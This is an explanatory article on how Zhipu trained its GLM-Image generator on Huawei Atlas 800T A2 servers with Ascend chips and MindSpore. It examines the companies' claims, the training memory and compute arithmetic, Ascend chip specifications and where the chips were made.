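# Training GLM-Image on Huawei Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore

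## Zhipu, Huawei and the parts of a training system

GLM-Image is an image generator that Zhipu, a Beijing artificial intelligence company, released on 14 January 2026. A user gives it a written description, or a picture and an instruction for changing it, and gets a new picture back. Zhipu said that it had trained the model on Chinese hardware and software throughout. The hardware was the Atlas 800T A2, a server from the Chinese technology group Huawei that carries Huawei's own Ascend chips. The software was MindSpore, which Huawei develops for building and training neural networks. According to Ding's Bloomberg report *China's Zhipu unveils new AI model trained on Huawei chips* (2026), the company called GLM-Image the first state-of-the-art multimodal model to complete its training on Ascend chips. ("Multimodal" means that a model handles more than one kind of data, here text and images.)

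Most developers train on chips from the American company Nvidia, and Ding noted that no other major AI firm in China had publicly advertised success with domestic ones. Huawei had announced in May 2025 that it trained a model, Pangu Pro MoE, on its Ascend chips. A customer's training run is better evidence that the chips are usable, because a chipmaker can assign as many of its own engineers to a project as it likes. Zhipu did not train GLM-Image entirely on its own, though. MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026), a Chinese-language post from the day of the release, credits Huawei's hardware and software with a series of optimisations that sped up the training.

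The model has 16 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, split between two parts. An autoregressive generator with 9 billion parameters predicts image tokens one after another, which determines the picture's content and layout. A diffusion decoder with 7 billion parameters then turns those tokens into a detailed picture by removing noise in steps. Zhipu published the trained parameters online, and its model card, *GLM-Image*, places the model as a whole under the MIT licence, which allows free use, modification and resale. Developers can also use the model through Zhipu's servers for 0.1 yuan, about 1.5 US cents, per image, according to TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China's First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026).

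### Zhipu and the US Entity List

Zhipu's official name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it markets itself overseas as Z.ai, according to Qi's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale* in the South China Morning Post. The company began in 2019 and has its roots in Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its GLM family of models includes language models, coding models and programs that operate a phone or a website for the user. In its draft listing document, Zhipu reported revenue of 312.4 million yuan for 2024, up from 57.4 million in 2022. The document also includes a ranking by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which put Zhipu second by revenue among China's developers of general-purpose large models, with 6.6% of the market.

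Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, six days before the release of GLM-Image. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on the listing, put the proceeds at about HK$4.35 billion and called the listing the world's first by a large AI model developer. *China's AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*, by Cha for Bloomberg, reported that the stock rose 13.2% on its first day. Ding put the gain since the listing at more than 80% by the day GLM-Image was announced. With new shareholders in its audience, Zhipu had a good reason to describe its training run favourably.

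Zhipu also had a reason to want Chinese chips. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the US government judges to be acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), covers ten entities that the government accused of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. The rule, in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 16 January. Its entry for Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. gives "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Co., Ltd." as aliases. The other nine entries are for separate firms, six of which have Zhipu in their names.

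Zhipu's suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer to it any item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), and officials review each application with a presumption of denial. The regulations cover American goods, software and technology, as well as some foreign-made products that depend on American technology. They also cover Nvidia's AI chips, so in practice Zhipu can no longer buy new ones through normal channels. The rule does not require Zhipu to stop using chips it already had, so the listing explains why the company would turn to Huawei but does not show that it had nothing else to train on.

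Zhipu rejected the decision at the time, saying that the listing lacked a factual basis and would not significantly affect its business because the company had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Over the following year, by Ding's account, Zhipu stepped up work with domestic chipmakers, including Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon. On the day GLM-Image was released, the US government issued revised criteria for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers. Zhipu's listing is a separate restriction, and easier terms for Chinese buyers in general would not remove it.

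### How developers train a model

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into a prediction through many layers of multiplication and addition. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it multiplies by. When training starts from scratch, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

The data enters the model as tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and in images it can be a code for a small region of the picture. An autoregressive model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, the data already contains the correct next token, so a formula can calculate how far off the prediction was, and this measure of error is called the loss.

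Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the company that hosts many of the world's open models, divides a training step into three operations:

- In the forward pass, the data runs through the network and yields predictions.
- In the backward pass, the software works back from the loss, layer by layer, and computes a gradient for each parameter: how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.
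- In the optimisation step, an algorithm called the optimiser moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In its simplest form, the last operation is *new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient*, where the learning rate is a small number the developers choose. A diffusion decoder is trained with the same three operations but on a different task. The developers add noise to a picture, the network predicts how to remove it, and the loss measures the prediction's error.

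Each training step changes the model very little but processes a lot of data. Hugging Face gives 4 to 60 million tokens per step as typical for recent language models. It cites a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that was trained on 14 trillion tokens at about 60 million per step, which comes to more than 230,000 steps.

Developers divide this work into stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the network processes a huge and varied collection of data. For general-purpose models, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). GLM-Image is far smaller than the leading models, so those figures don't indicate how many chips it needed. Post-training comes next and needs less computation. It includes supervised fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning,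 in which the developers score the model's outputs and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters no longer change, and each request needs only forward passes.

A claim to have trained a model on certain chips can therefore refer to all or only some of these stages. If the model has two parts, the claim can refer to both or only one.

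### Why training is harder than inference

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token of training data, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Lecturers at Linköping University (2025) estimated that Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the American company Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations. At 40% of peak speed, one Nvidia A100 chip would need about 71,600 days, or 196 years, to do this, and the university's Berzelius computer, which has 480 of these chips, would need 150 days. The generator in GLM-Image is close to this size, but Zhipu began from a language model it had already trained, so these figures show the scale of such work and are not an estimate of Zhipu's own run.

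Memory is a stricter limit, since a training step that does not fit cannot run at all. For inference, the chips have to hold the parameters, usually at 2 bytes each, and some working data. For training they also hold the gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters, and two running averages per parameter that Adam, the most common optimiser, relies on. Hugging Face's byte counts for this standard recipe, multiplied by the sizes of GLM-Image's two parts, give the following:

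| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | Generator (9 billion) | Decoder (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 18 GB | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 18 GB | 14 GB |
| Precise copy of the parameters | 4 | 36 GB | 28 GB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 72 GB | 56 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 144 GB | 112 GB |

Zhipu's recipe may differ. In a guest lecture at the University of Maryland, Narayanan counted 18 bytes per parameter, because the system he described stores gradients at 4 bytes instead of 2. Either way, the total is more than the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, and it doesn't include the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. Activations grow with the amount of data in each step and can take up more memory than anything else.

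Inference for both parts together needs only the 32 GB in the first row. vLLM's *GLM Image*, a guide to running the model on a single H100-class chip, gives a similar figure of roughly 33 GB for the weights. At the release, Zhipu recommended more than 80 GB on one chip, or several chips, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference*, but one machine is still enough.

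Training has to be spread over many chips, which then have to exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and at the end of each step the chips combine their gradients so that the copies stay identical. For larger models, engineers also split single layers across chips, which requires further data exchange in the middle of the calculation. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, so the network and the software that schedules the exchange affect the speed as much as the chips do. Because the chips work in step, a single slow or broken one can hold up all the others, whereas separate inference requests don't depend on each other.

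Training software also needs a backward version of every type of calculation in the network, which inference never uses. Small numerical errors that would be invisible in one picture can build up over a hundred thousand training steps until the loss stops falling. This helps explain why Chinese chips were used for inference first. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (October 2025) described capable Chinese models that ran on Huawei and Cambricon chips, but only "some models starting to be trained" on domestic chips.

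### Chips, servers and frameworks

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Most of these multiplications don't depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units, called an accelerator, can do many of them at once. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the company first designed such chips to draw images for video games. Google calls its accelerators TPUs, and Huawei calls its Ascend chips neural processing units (NPUs).

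An accelerator cannot run a training program by itself. It sits in a server, a computer that also contains ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and network connections. In the Atlas 800T A2, the CPUs are also Huawei's own, branded Kunpeng. Engineers call the CPU side the host and the accelerators the devices. The host runs the program, prepares the data and sends work to the devices, which carry it out.

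The unit of that work is the operator, a single computing step such as a matrix multiplication. Developers do not normally write operators themselves. They describe the network in Python using a framework, a software package that breaks the description into operators, works out the backward pass automatically and sends everything to the devices in the right order. PyTorch, originally developed at Meta, is the most widely used framework, and MindSpore is Huawei's counterpart. Another layer of software below the framework provides a fast version of each operator for one make of chip.

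If the host issues operators more slowly than the devices finish them, the devices sit idle. This problem has little to do with the quality of the accelerator. The MindSpore post describes it on servers that combine CPUs and NPUs.

### Why most developers use Nvidia

Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon for most of the rest, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The investment firm Air Street's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers name each type of hardware, and Nvidia's lead there is even larger. Mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 series rose by 56% in a year, but only from 137 to 213, fewer than half as many as for Nvidia's American rival AMD. These counts may miss companies that train on Huawei chips but never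 publish a paper.

Much of Nvidia's lead comes from software. The company introduced CUDA, its system for general-purpose GPU programming, in 2007, years before neural networks became a large business. When researchers found that GPUs could train their networks many times faster than CPUs, CUDA was already available. Nvidia then added libraries of finely tuned operators and of routines for moving data between chips, and the developers of PyTorch and other frameworks built on these. Researchers publish code tested on Nvidia chips, and the teams that build on it buy Nvidia chips because the code is known to work on them.

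A rival therefore has to offer extensive software as well as a fast chip. Each operator in a model needs a version for the new hardware that handles both the forward and backward passes, and each communication routine needs a version too. If one is missing or slow, developers must write their own or change the model. Huawei offers a complete set of replacements: Ascend for the GPU, a layer called CANN for CUDA and its libraries, and MindSpore for PyTorch.

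Zhipu still caters to Nvidia's customers. The sample code on the *GLM-Image* model card uses PyTorch and loads the model onto a device named "cuda". This code is for running the finished model, so it isn't evidence of which chips trained it, but it does show that Zhipu expected most of its users to have Nvidia chips.

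## What Zhipu and Huawei said about the training run

Zhipu's announcement and the MindSpore post, both published in Chinese on 14 January 2026, contain almost everything the two companies have disclosed about the run. Zhipu's English technical blog and the model card contain no information about the training hardware.

### The wording of the announcements

Zhipu claimed in the headline of its Chinese announcement that it had carried out the full training process on domestic chips. The more detailed claim further down covers only the model's "autoregressive structure", which Zhipu said it had built on the Atlas 800T A2 and MindSpore, from data preprocessing to large-scale training. Taken literally, this includes the generator but not the diffusion decoder.

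The MindSpore post has the same gap between the general claim and the detail. These are its main phrases in close translation:

| Chinese | Close translation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 自主创新算力底座 | independently innovated computing base | The hardware and software together |
| 从数据到训练的全流程支撑 | full-process support from data to training | Huawei's contribution |
| 全程训练的SOTA模型 | SOTA model trained the whole way through | The model, with no part singled out |
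| 模型的自回归结构 | the model's autoregressive structure | One of the model's two parts |
| 从数据预处理到大规模训练 | from data preprocessing to large-scale training | The work on the autoregressive structure |

("SOTA", which the Chinese text has in Latin letters, is short for "state of the art".)

"Support" is a weaker claim than "trained". Huawei's products could support every stage even if Zhipu ran some of the work on other machines. "Trained the whole way through" rules that out if it refers to both the generator and the decoder. Elsewhere, the post says Huawei's software features sped up data processing, pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This implies that Zhipu ran all four on Ascend, but not that it did so for both parts of the model.

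The phrase "autoregressive structure" may be careless shorthand for the whole hybrid design. The post is loosely edited and calls the diffusion part a "decoder" in the opening paragraph but an "encoder" in the list below it. The post also mentions a feature that stabilizes the later training of diffusion models, which would be odd to include if Zhipu had trained the decoder elsewhere.

The lack of hardware information in English isn't evidence against the Chinese claim either, since a model card is mainly instructions for users. Ding noted that Beijing supports the development and adoption of home-grown AI chips, so the claim had an additional audience in China.

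### What the claim would need to be true

Descriptions of GLM-Image as a "first" vary in scope. The headline of the MindSpore post calls it the first *multimodal* state-of-the-art model, but the body twice omits "multimodal", which widens the claim to state-of-the-art models of any kind. According to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026), Zhipu called it the first in China. *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter The Batch, calls it the first *open-source* multimodal model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) makes the broadest claim, calling it China's first fully domestically trained AI model.

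That last version is wrong if Huawei's account of Pangu Pro MoE is right. tech360.tv's *Zhipu AI Advances China's Chip Independence With Huawei-Trained Model*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report, also mentions earlier disclosures by second-tier developers such as iFlytek. The narrow version could well be true, but "first" can only mean the first announced. Nobody outside the industry can check the claim fully, because developers often don't disclose their hardware. ByteDance, for example, has not said which chips it used for its image generator Seedream 4.5.

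"Multimodal" is the easiest part of the claim to meet, because handling text and images is enough. The word matters mostly because it narrows Zhipu's claim to be first, so a language model that another company had already trained on Ascend would not count against it.

"State of the art" normally means the best result anyone has achieved, but here it holds only for drawing written text inside pictures, and only among models that anyone can download. The MindSpore post supports the term with first place among these open models on two tests of text accuracy. Zhipu's *GLM-Image* model card puts the model on a par with mainstream diffusion models on general image quality, where it scores below several competitors.

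"Full process" is the most demanding part of the claim, because it requires Zhipu to have run every stage on Ascend for both the generator and the decoder. Read strictly, it also requires that nothing in the finished model came from training on other chips. The model card identifies GLM-4-9B-0414 as the existing language model behind the generator but has no information on where Zhipu trained it. This gap doesn't matter on a looser reading, which counts only the work on GLM-Image itself. The claim also concerns the successful run. Developers usually try many designs at small scale first, and neither company has disclosed where Zhipu did that.

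"Domestic" can refer to where the chips were designed or where they were made. Huawei designed both the accelerators and the CPUs, so they are domestic in the first sense. For the second, a Chinese factory would have to have made the chips and, arguably, their memory. Zhipu's headline uses "domestic chips", which readers could take in either sense. The MindSpore post uses "independently innovated" instead, and Zhipu called the platform "domestically developed" in the statement that Ding quoted. Both of these are claims about design and don't specify where the chips were made.

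Zhipu told reporters that the run "proves the feasibility" of training high-performance multimodal models on Chinese technology. The MindSpore post likewise concludes that such technology can "also" produce leading models. One successful run is enough to show feasibility. Neither company claimed that Ascend was faster, cheaper or more reliable than Nvidia's chips, and judging that would require quite different information.

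### What the companies disclosed and what they left out

| Subject | What Zhipu and Huawei disclosed |
|---|---|
| Server | Atlas 800T A2 |
| Exact chip | Ascend, without a model number |
| Number of servers and chips | Nothing |
| Software | MindSpore and CANN, without version numbers |
| Starting point | GLM-4-9B-0414, for the generator |
| Stages | Data processing, pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
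| Dates and duration | Nothing |
| Training data | Tokens per picture, but no total of images or tokens |
| Speed | Gains of 10% to 20% from individual changes, without a baseline |
| Utilisation | Nothing |
| Energy and cost | Nothing |
| Failures and restarts | Nothing |
| Comparison with Nvidia chips | Nothing |
| Training code | None in the model card or the MindSpore post |

The most serious omissions are the number of chips, the duration and the amount of data, because an outsider could combine them to work out how well the system ran. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. With the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it comes to roughly

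*utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip)*

Zhipu has published the generator's parameter count, and the peak speed is in the hardware specifications. The other three quantities are unknown. The MindSpore post describes low overall utilisation as the problem Huawei's changes addressed, but gives no utilisation figures from before or after the changes.

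Even the amount of computation used for training is unclear. According to the model card, the generator first produces a compact version of a picture in about 256 tokens and then expands it to between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, depending on the resolution. If Zhipu had trained on 100 million pictures of 1,000 tokens each, the generator would have needed about 5 × 10²¹ operations. With 2 billion pictures of 4,000 tokens each, it would have needed about 4 × 10²³, or 80 times as many. Both datasets are hypothetical, but both are consistent with the announcements. The larger run would be a much better test of whether many Ascend chips can work together for weeks than the smaller one, which would be a modest job for a small cluster.

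Zhipu and Huawei did not say whether the training run had failures. A run can succeed after dozens of crashes if engineers restart it each time from a saved copy of the parameters, and the finished model would look the same. A company deciding whether to buy these servers might care more about the number of interruptions and the engineering time they required than about the peak speed.

Zhipu has not released its training code with a description of the data, which could let outsiders answer some of these questions. The material available for Huawei hardware only helps people run the finished model. The MindSpore post links to an inference guide and a ready-made software package. A similar guide, GitCode's *HuggingFace镜像/GLM-Image*, covers the Atlas 800I A2, a related Huawei server, and describes a setup that needs only one card. Its list of required software includes PyTorch and MindIE, Huawei's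 inference software, but not MindSpore. Developers often train in one framework and publish for another, so this doesn't contradict the training claim, but users cannot confirm MindSpore's role by running the model.

No known technical paper on GLM-Image or Huawei conference talk about the run fills these gaps. The closest figure to a cost is Zhipu AI's research and development spending for 2025, which its annual results put at 3.18 billion yuan. That covers the whole company, so it only shows that the part of the run that fell in 2025 cost less than this. Mo and Chen, who covered the results call on 31 March 2026 for Reuters, reported that chief executive Zhang Peng said the inference efficiency of domestic chips "rivals that of the world's leading foreign chips", a claim that doesn't cover training.

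### How the press reported it

The first reports relied on the companies' own account and did not independently confirm it. In her Bloomberg story, Ding called the announcement a significant milestone for Huawei and attributed the technical claims to Zhipu. The Register, a British technology news site, focused on the server's hardware. The English reports from TMTPost and tech360.tv repeated the broad claim about the entire process, from data preparation to model training, but left out the detail about the autoregressive structure.

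The tech360.tv article cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said that Ascend worked for smaller models like GLM-Image but that its suitability for Zhipu's flagship language models was still undetermined. The article also reported that GLM-Image lagged behind Seedream 4.5. This is true of most of the tests on the model card, but GLM-Image got more words right on one of the text-drawing tests.

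Other articles added details that neither company had given. The clearest example is *The Silicon Great Wall Cracks* (2026), published by TokenRing, a company that sells AI software. It identifies the chip as the Ascend 910C without citing a source. It describes the model as trained "from scratch", which the model card contradicts, and credits Zhipu's engineers with achieving "parity" after a comparison with Nvidia's H100, although the companies published no such comparison. It also dates Zhipu's addition to the Entity List to early 2024, a year too early, and gives the size of the share sale first as $7.5 billion and later as just over $558 million. The second figure matches the reported proceeds.

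A post on the Chinese developer site Juejin, also titled *GLM-Image*, says the run used a cluster of 64 cards and MindSpore 2.0. The card count is the main number missing from the formula above, but the post gives no source for it, and its description of the model's architecture doesn't match Zhipu's, so there is no good reason to rely on it.

*How GLM-Image Generates High‑Quality Text‑to‑Image on Huawei Ascend Chips*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, contains smaller distortions that also change the meaning. It turns "reinforcement learning" into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a specific method in which people's judgements determine the scores. It also lists the training scripts among the files that Zhipu made public, again without evidence. It calls the diffusion part an "encoder", as the MindSpore post does once, which suggests that both drew on the same promotional text.

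Several writers made similar claims about GLM-5, the language model Zhipu released next. TokenRing, citing unnamed "sources close to the company", reported that Zhipu was testing it on 100,000 Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* attributes to Reuters a report that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Ascend. Zhipu had not confirmed that report.

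## The Atlas 800T A2 server: specifications and origin of the chips

Zhipu named the server it used, the Atlas 800T A2, but not the chip. Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* lists this server in the Atlas A2 series, the second of its three series of training machines. Machines in this series use second-generation Ascend 910 chips, usually called the 910B. The third generation, the 910C, belongs to the Atlas A3 series, so TokenRing's unsourced statement that Zhipu trained GLM-Image on the 910C doesn't fit the server Zhipu named.

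### What is in the server

The 910B comes in several versions, and Huawei's documents don't show which one Zhipu had. The *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide* (2025), which covers the inference machine from the same generation, lists "Kunpeng 920 and Ascend 910 AI Processors", with no letter after the number. Huawei also called the original 2019 chip "Ascend 910", and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), an engineering paper about a machine with 910C chips, uses the same name for those. Two models of the original chip were named "910 B" and "910 B Pro", with a space before the B.

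CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted out these names using technical documents on the chips and on more than 20 servers. It found at least four models of the second generation, the 910B1 to the 910B4. The first three have 64 GB of memory, which the chip can read at 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s). The 910B4 has 32 GB, which it can read at 0.8 TB/s. Chipmakers state peak speed in TFLOPS, trillions of operations per second, usually for the 16-bit numbers used in most training. The fastest 910B reaches 400 TFLOPS, the 910B3 reaches 313 and the 910B4 reaches 280. Neither Zhipu nor Huawei has ruled out the 910B4, though a buyer who wanted to train models would have good reason to avoid it.

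Some of the other specifications have to come from related machines:

| Part | Likely specification of the Atlas 800T A2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 × Ascend 910B | Predecessor and another A2 machine |
| CPUs | Kunpeng 920, probably 4 | Inference version and predecessor |
| Accelerator memory | 8 × 64 GB = 512 GB | 910B1, 910B2 and 910B3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s per chip | 910B1, 910B2 and 910B3 |
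| Peak 16-bit rate | 2.5 to 3.2 thousand TFLOPS | 8 × 313 to 8 × 400 |
| Links inside the server | About 392 GB/s per chip | Third-party list |
| Network between servers | 200 gigabits per second per chip | Another A2 machine and third-party list |
| Power | About 6 kW | Estimate |

The Atlas 800T A2 almost certainly has eight Ascend chips. Its predecessor, the Atlas 800 model 9000, had eight Ascend 910 chips and four Kunpeng 920 processors, according to a Huawei datasheet (2021). The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of language models from China Telecom, describes a cluster of Atlas 900 A2 machines with eight accelerators in each node. These machines are from the same series as Zhipu's server.

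The eight chips exchange data through HCCS, Huawei's own type of link. On the first-generation chip, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and analyses them, counted three HCCS ports of 30 GB/s each, enough to connect four chips directly to one another. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, a third-party specification page, lists an HCCS bandwidth of 392 GB/s for the 910B. This is only a rough guide, because the page also lists 32 cores for the chip and CSET found no more than 25. For traffic between servers, the TeleChat cluster used 200-gigabit Ethernet with RoCE, a protocol that lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Two hundred gigabits is 25 gigabytes, so data moves between servers at only 25 GB/s, compared with perhaps 392 GB/s between neighbouring chips and 1,600 GB/s between a chip and its own memory.

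The power figure is the least certain. The predecessor drew at most 5.6 kW, half of it for its eight accelerator cards at 350 W each. EvoKernel lists 400 W for a 910B. If the rest of the server draws as much as before, the total is about 6 kW.

### How the chip works

A 910B has 20 to 25 units called AI cores. Each usually consists of one cube core and two vector cores, according to *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (Wróblewski, Gottardo and Zouzias, 2025), a paper from Huawei's research centre in Zurich. The cube core multiplies matrices. The vector cores do almost everything else, including adding lists of numbers, converting number formats and calculating sums. Every core also has a small scalar unit, which works out memory addresses, controls loops and sends instructions to the other parts.

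Nearly all of the chip's speed comes from the cube cores. CSET calculated the peak rate of each 910B model with one formula:

*peak rate = 8,704 operations per core per cycle × number of cores × clock speed*

For the 910B3, with 20 cores at 1.8 billion cycles per second, this gives 313 TFLOPS. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, lists 294.9 TFLOPS for a 910B with 20 cores. Huawei's figure is higher because it includes the vector cores. Dividing 294.9 TFLOPS by the number of cores and the clock speed gives 8,192 operations per core per cycle, enough to multiply two 16-by-16 matrices (4,096 multiplications and as many additions). The other 512 operations in Huawei's figure come from the vector cores, which contribute little to matrix multiplication, so 295 TFLOPS is the better figure for judging training speed. CSET noticed that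 Huawei had not counted the vector units in the first generation, and estimated that counting them produced a quarter of the advertised improvement from 320 to 400 TFLOPS.

The cube and vector cores have separate local memories and no direct connection. The numbers take a long route through the chip:

1. A unit called the memory transfer engine copies a block of input from the main memory into the cube core's 512 KB L1 buffer and then into two 64 KB buffers next to the arithmetic.
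2. The cube core multiplies the blocks and adds up the results in a 128 KB output buffer.
3. If the next operation needs a vector core, the result goes back out to the main memory or to the L2 cache, a faster 192 MB store that all the cores share.
4. The vector core's own transfer engine loads the result into a 192 KB working buffer. The vector core processes it there, and the result goes out again.

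The buffer sizes come from *AMLA* (2025), a paper on programming the 910C, whose two halves each work much like a 910B. *AscendFHE* (2026), which covers encryption on the 910B3, gives the same vector buffer size.

The long route matters because neural networks alternate between matrix and vector work. In an attention layer, where the network calculates how much each token should draw on the others, the chip multiplies two matrices, turns the results into proportions and multiplies again. Calculating the proportions is vector work, so the data has to leave the cube core and come back. Xue and colleagues report an L2 cache bandwidth of 7.86 TB/s, almost five times that of the main memory, so a program runs much faster if it cuts the work into pieces that fit in the cache. The programmer also has to make sure no core reads a result before another has finished writing it.

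Wróblewski and colleagues sped up the calculation of running totals, which is normally vector work, by rewriting it as matrix multiplication so that a cube core did most of the adding. On long lists, it ran 5 to 9.6 times as fast. Even so, the Huawei researchers' version for the whole chip used at most 37.5% of the theoretical memory bandwidth. Running totals depend more on memory bandwidth than large matrix multiplications do, so this result is a poor guide to overall training speed.

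### Comparison with Nvidia's chips and later Ascend chips

| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B3 | 295 TFLOPS (313 with vector units) | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 TFLOPS | 80 GB | 2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 TFLOPS | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 758 TFLOPS | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, in the Atlas 650E server | 425 TFLOPS | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |

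The 910B3's specifications are close to those of the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. It has slightly lower arithmetic throughput and a fifth less memory than the 80 GB A100 that Nvidia sells in eight-chip servers. The H100 is more than three times as fast as either chip. CSET concluded that the 910B was a genuine Chinese alternative to the A100, but noted that the original Ascend 910 had matched the A100's specifications and performed worse in practice.

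The 910C gets most of its extra speed from having two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in a single package. The table gives their combined figures. Huawei was already selling the 910C when Zhipu released GLM-Image, so Zhipu did not train on the best Ascend chip available.

The 950 series is harder to compare. Huawei's *Atlas 800 AI Server* page lists a newer server, the Atlas 650E, with eight 950DT chips and 3,400 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. That is 425 per chip, well below the 910C. The chips run almost twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910B and 910C have no hardware for. They also read memory faster than the 910C. The server uses about 14.5 kW. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists a 950DT with 144 GB of memory and a related chip, the 950PR, with 128 GB and a bandwidth of only 1.6 TB/s. A developer who repeated Zhipu's run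 on the 950 would gain most by switching to 8-bit numbers, which takes care because they are less precise.

### Why the model does not fit on one chip

At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, training GLM-Image's generator takes 144 GB of memory and training its decoder takes 112 GB, not counting activations. Neither fits on a single 64 GB chip, but a server with 512 GB can hold both at once with half its memory left over.

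Plain data parallelism is therefore impossible, and the chips have to divide up at least part of the 144 GB. With eight chips, there are several ways to do this for the generator:

| What each chip holds | Memory used per chip | Left for activations, of 64 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 144 GB | Does not fit |
| All parameters and gradients, one eighth of the rest | 49.5 GB | 14.5 GB |
| All parameters, one eighth of the rest | 33.75 GB | 30.25 GB |
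| One eighth of everything | 18 GB | 46 GB |

In the second row, for example, the parameters and gradients together take 4 bytes per parameter, or 36 GB for 9 billion parameters. The higher-precision copy of the parameters and Adam's running averages take another 12 bytes per parameter, or 108 GB, and an eighth of that is 13.5 GB. If Zhipu's servers had the 910B4, which has 32 GB of memory, only the setup in the last row would fit.

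Dividing everything saves the most memory but increases traffic. Each chip holds an eighth of the 18 GB of parameters and must fetch the other 15.75 GB from the other chips during the forward pass, and again during the backward pass. One fetch takes 0.04 seconds at 392 GB/s and 0.63 seconds at 25 GB/s, the speed of the network between servers. A chip that processes 10,000 tokens per step would need about 1.8 seconds for its calculations at peak speed, so two fetches over the network would take more than two thirds as long as the calculations. Engineers can offset some of this delay by fetching the next layer while the chip works on the current one. They also try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a server.

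The memory calculation shows that one server is enough to train either part, but not how many Zhipu used. Based on the amount of computation, a handful of servers and several hundred are both plausible. If a server with eight 910B3 chips reaches 40% of its peak rate, training on the smaller of the two hypothetical datasets considered earlier, with 100 million pictures, would take one server about two months. Training on the larger one, with 2 billion pictures, would take one server almost 14 years, or 100 servers 50 days.

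### Who made the chips

HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, designs the Ascend chips, so the claim that Zhipu used no American chips is true of the accelerators. It is much less clear whether they are "domestic" in the sense of being made in China.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, manufactured the first generation of the Ascend 910. It had to stop in 2020, when the US government extended its export controls to foreign factories that use American technology. The 910B appeared in Huawei's documents in 2022. CSET believes that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes it with its N+2 process, one of the most advanced in the country. CSET's main physical evidence is that the 910B has 20 to 25 active cores, while the original chip had 30 to 32 very similar ones. This reduction fits a difficult move to a Chinese factory, because either so many cores were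 defective that Huawei had to switch some off, or Huawei designed a smaller die to get more chips from SMIC's limited capacity.

TechInsights took apart at least one of Huawei's accelerators and found a 910B made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) cites a Reuters report that TSMC informed the US authorities. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) summarises another Reuters report, which said that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC identical to the one in the 910B, and that TSMC stopped supplying it. Sophgo's order is a possible explanation for how the chips got to Huawei, but the match does not prove it.

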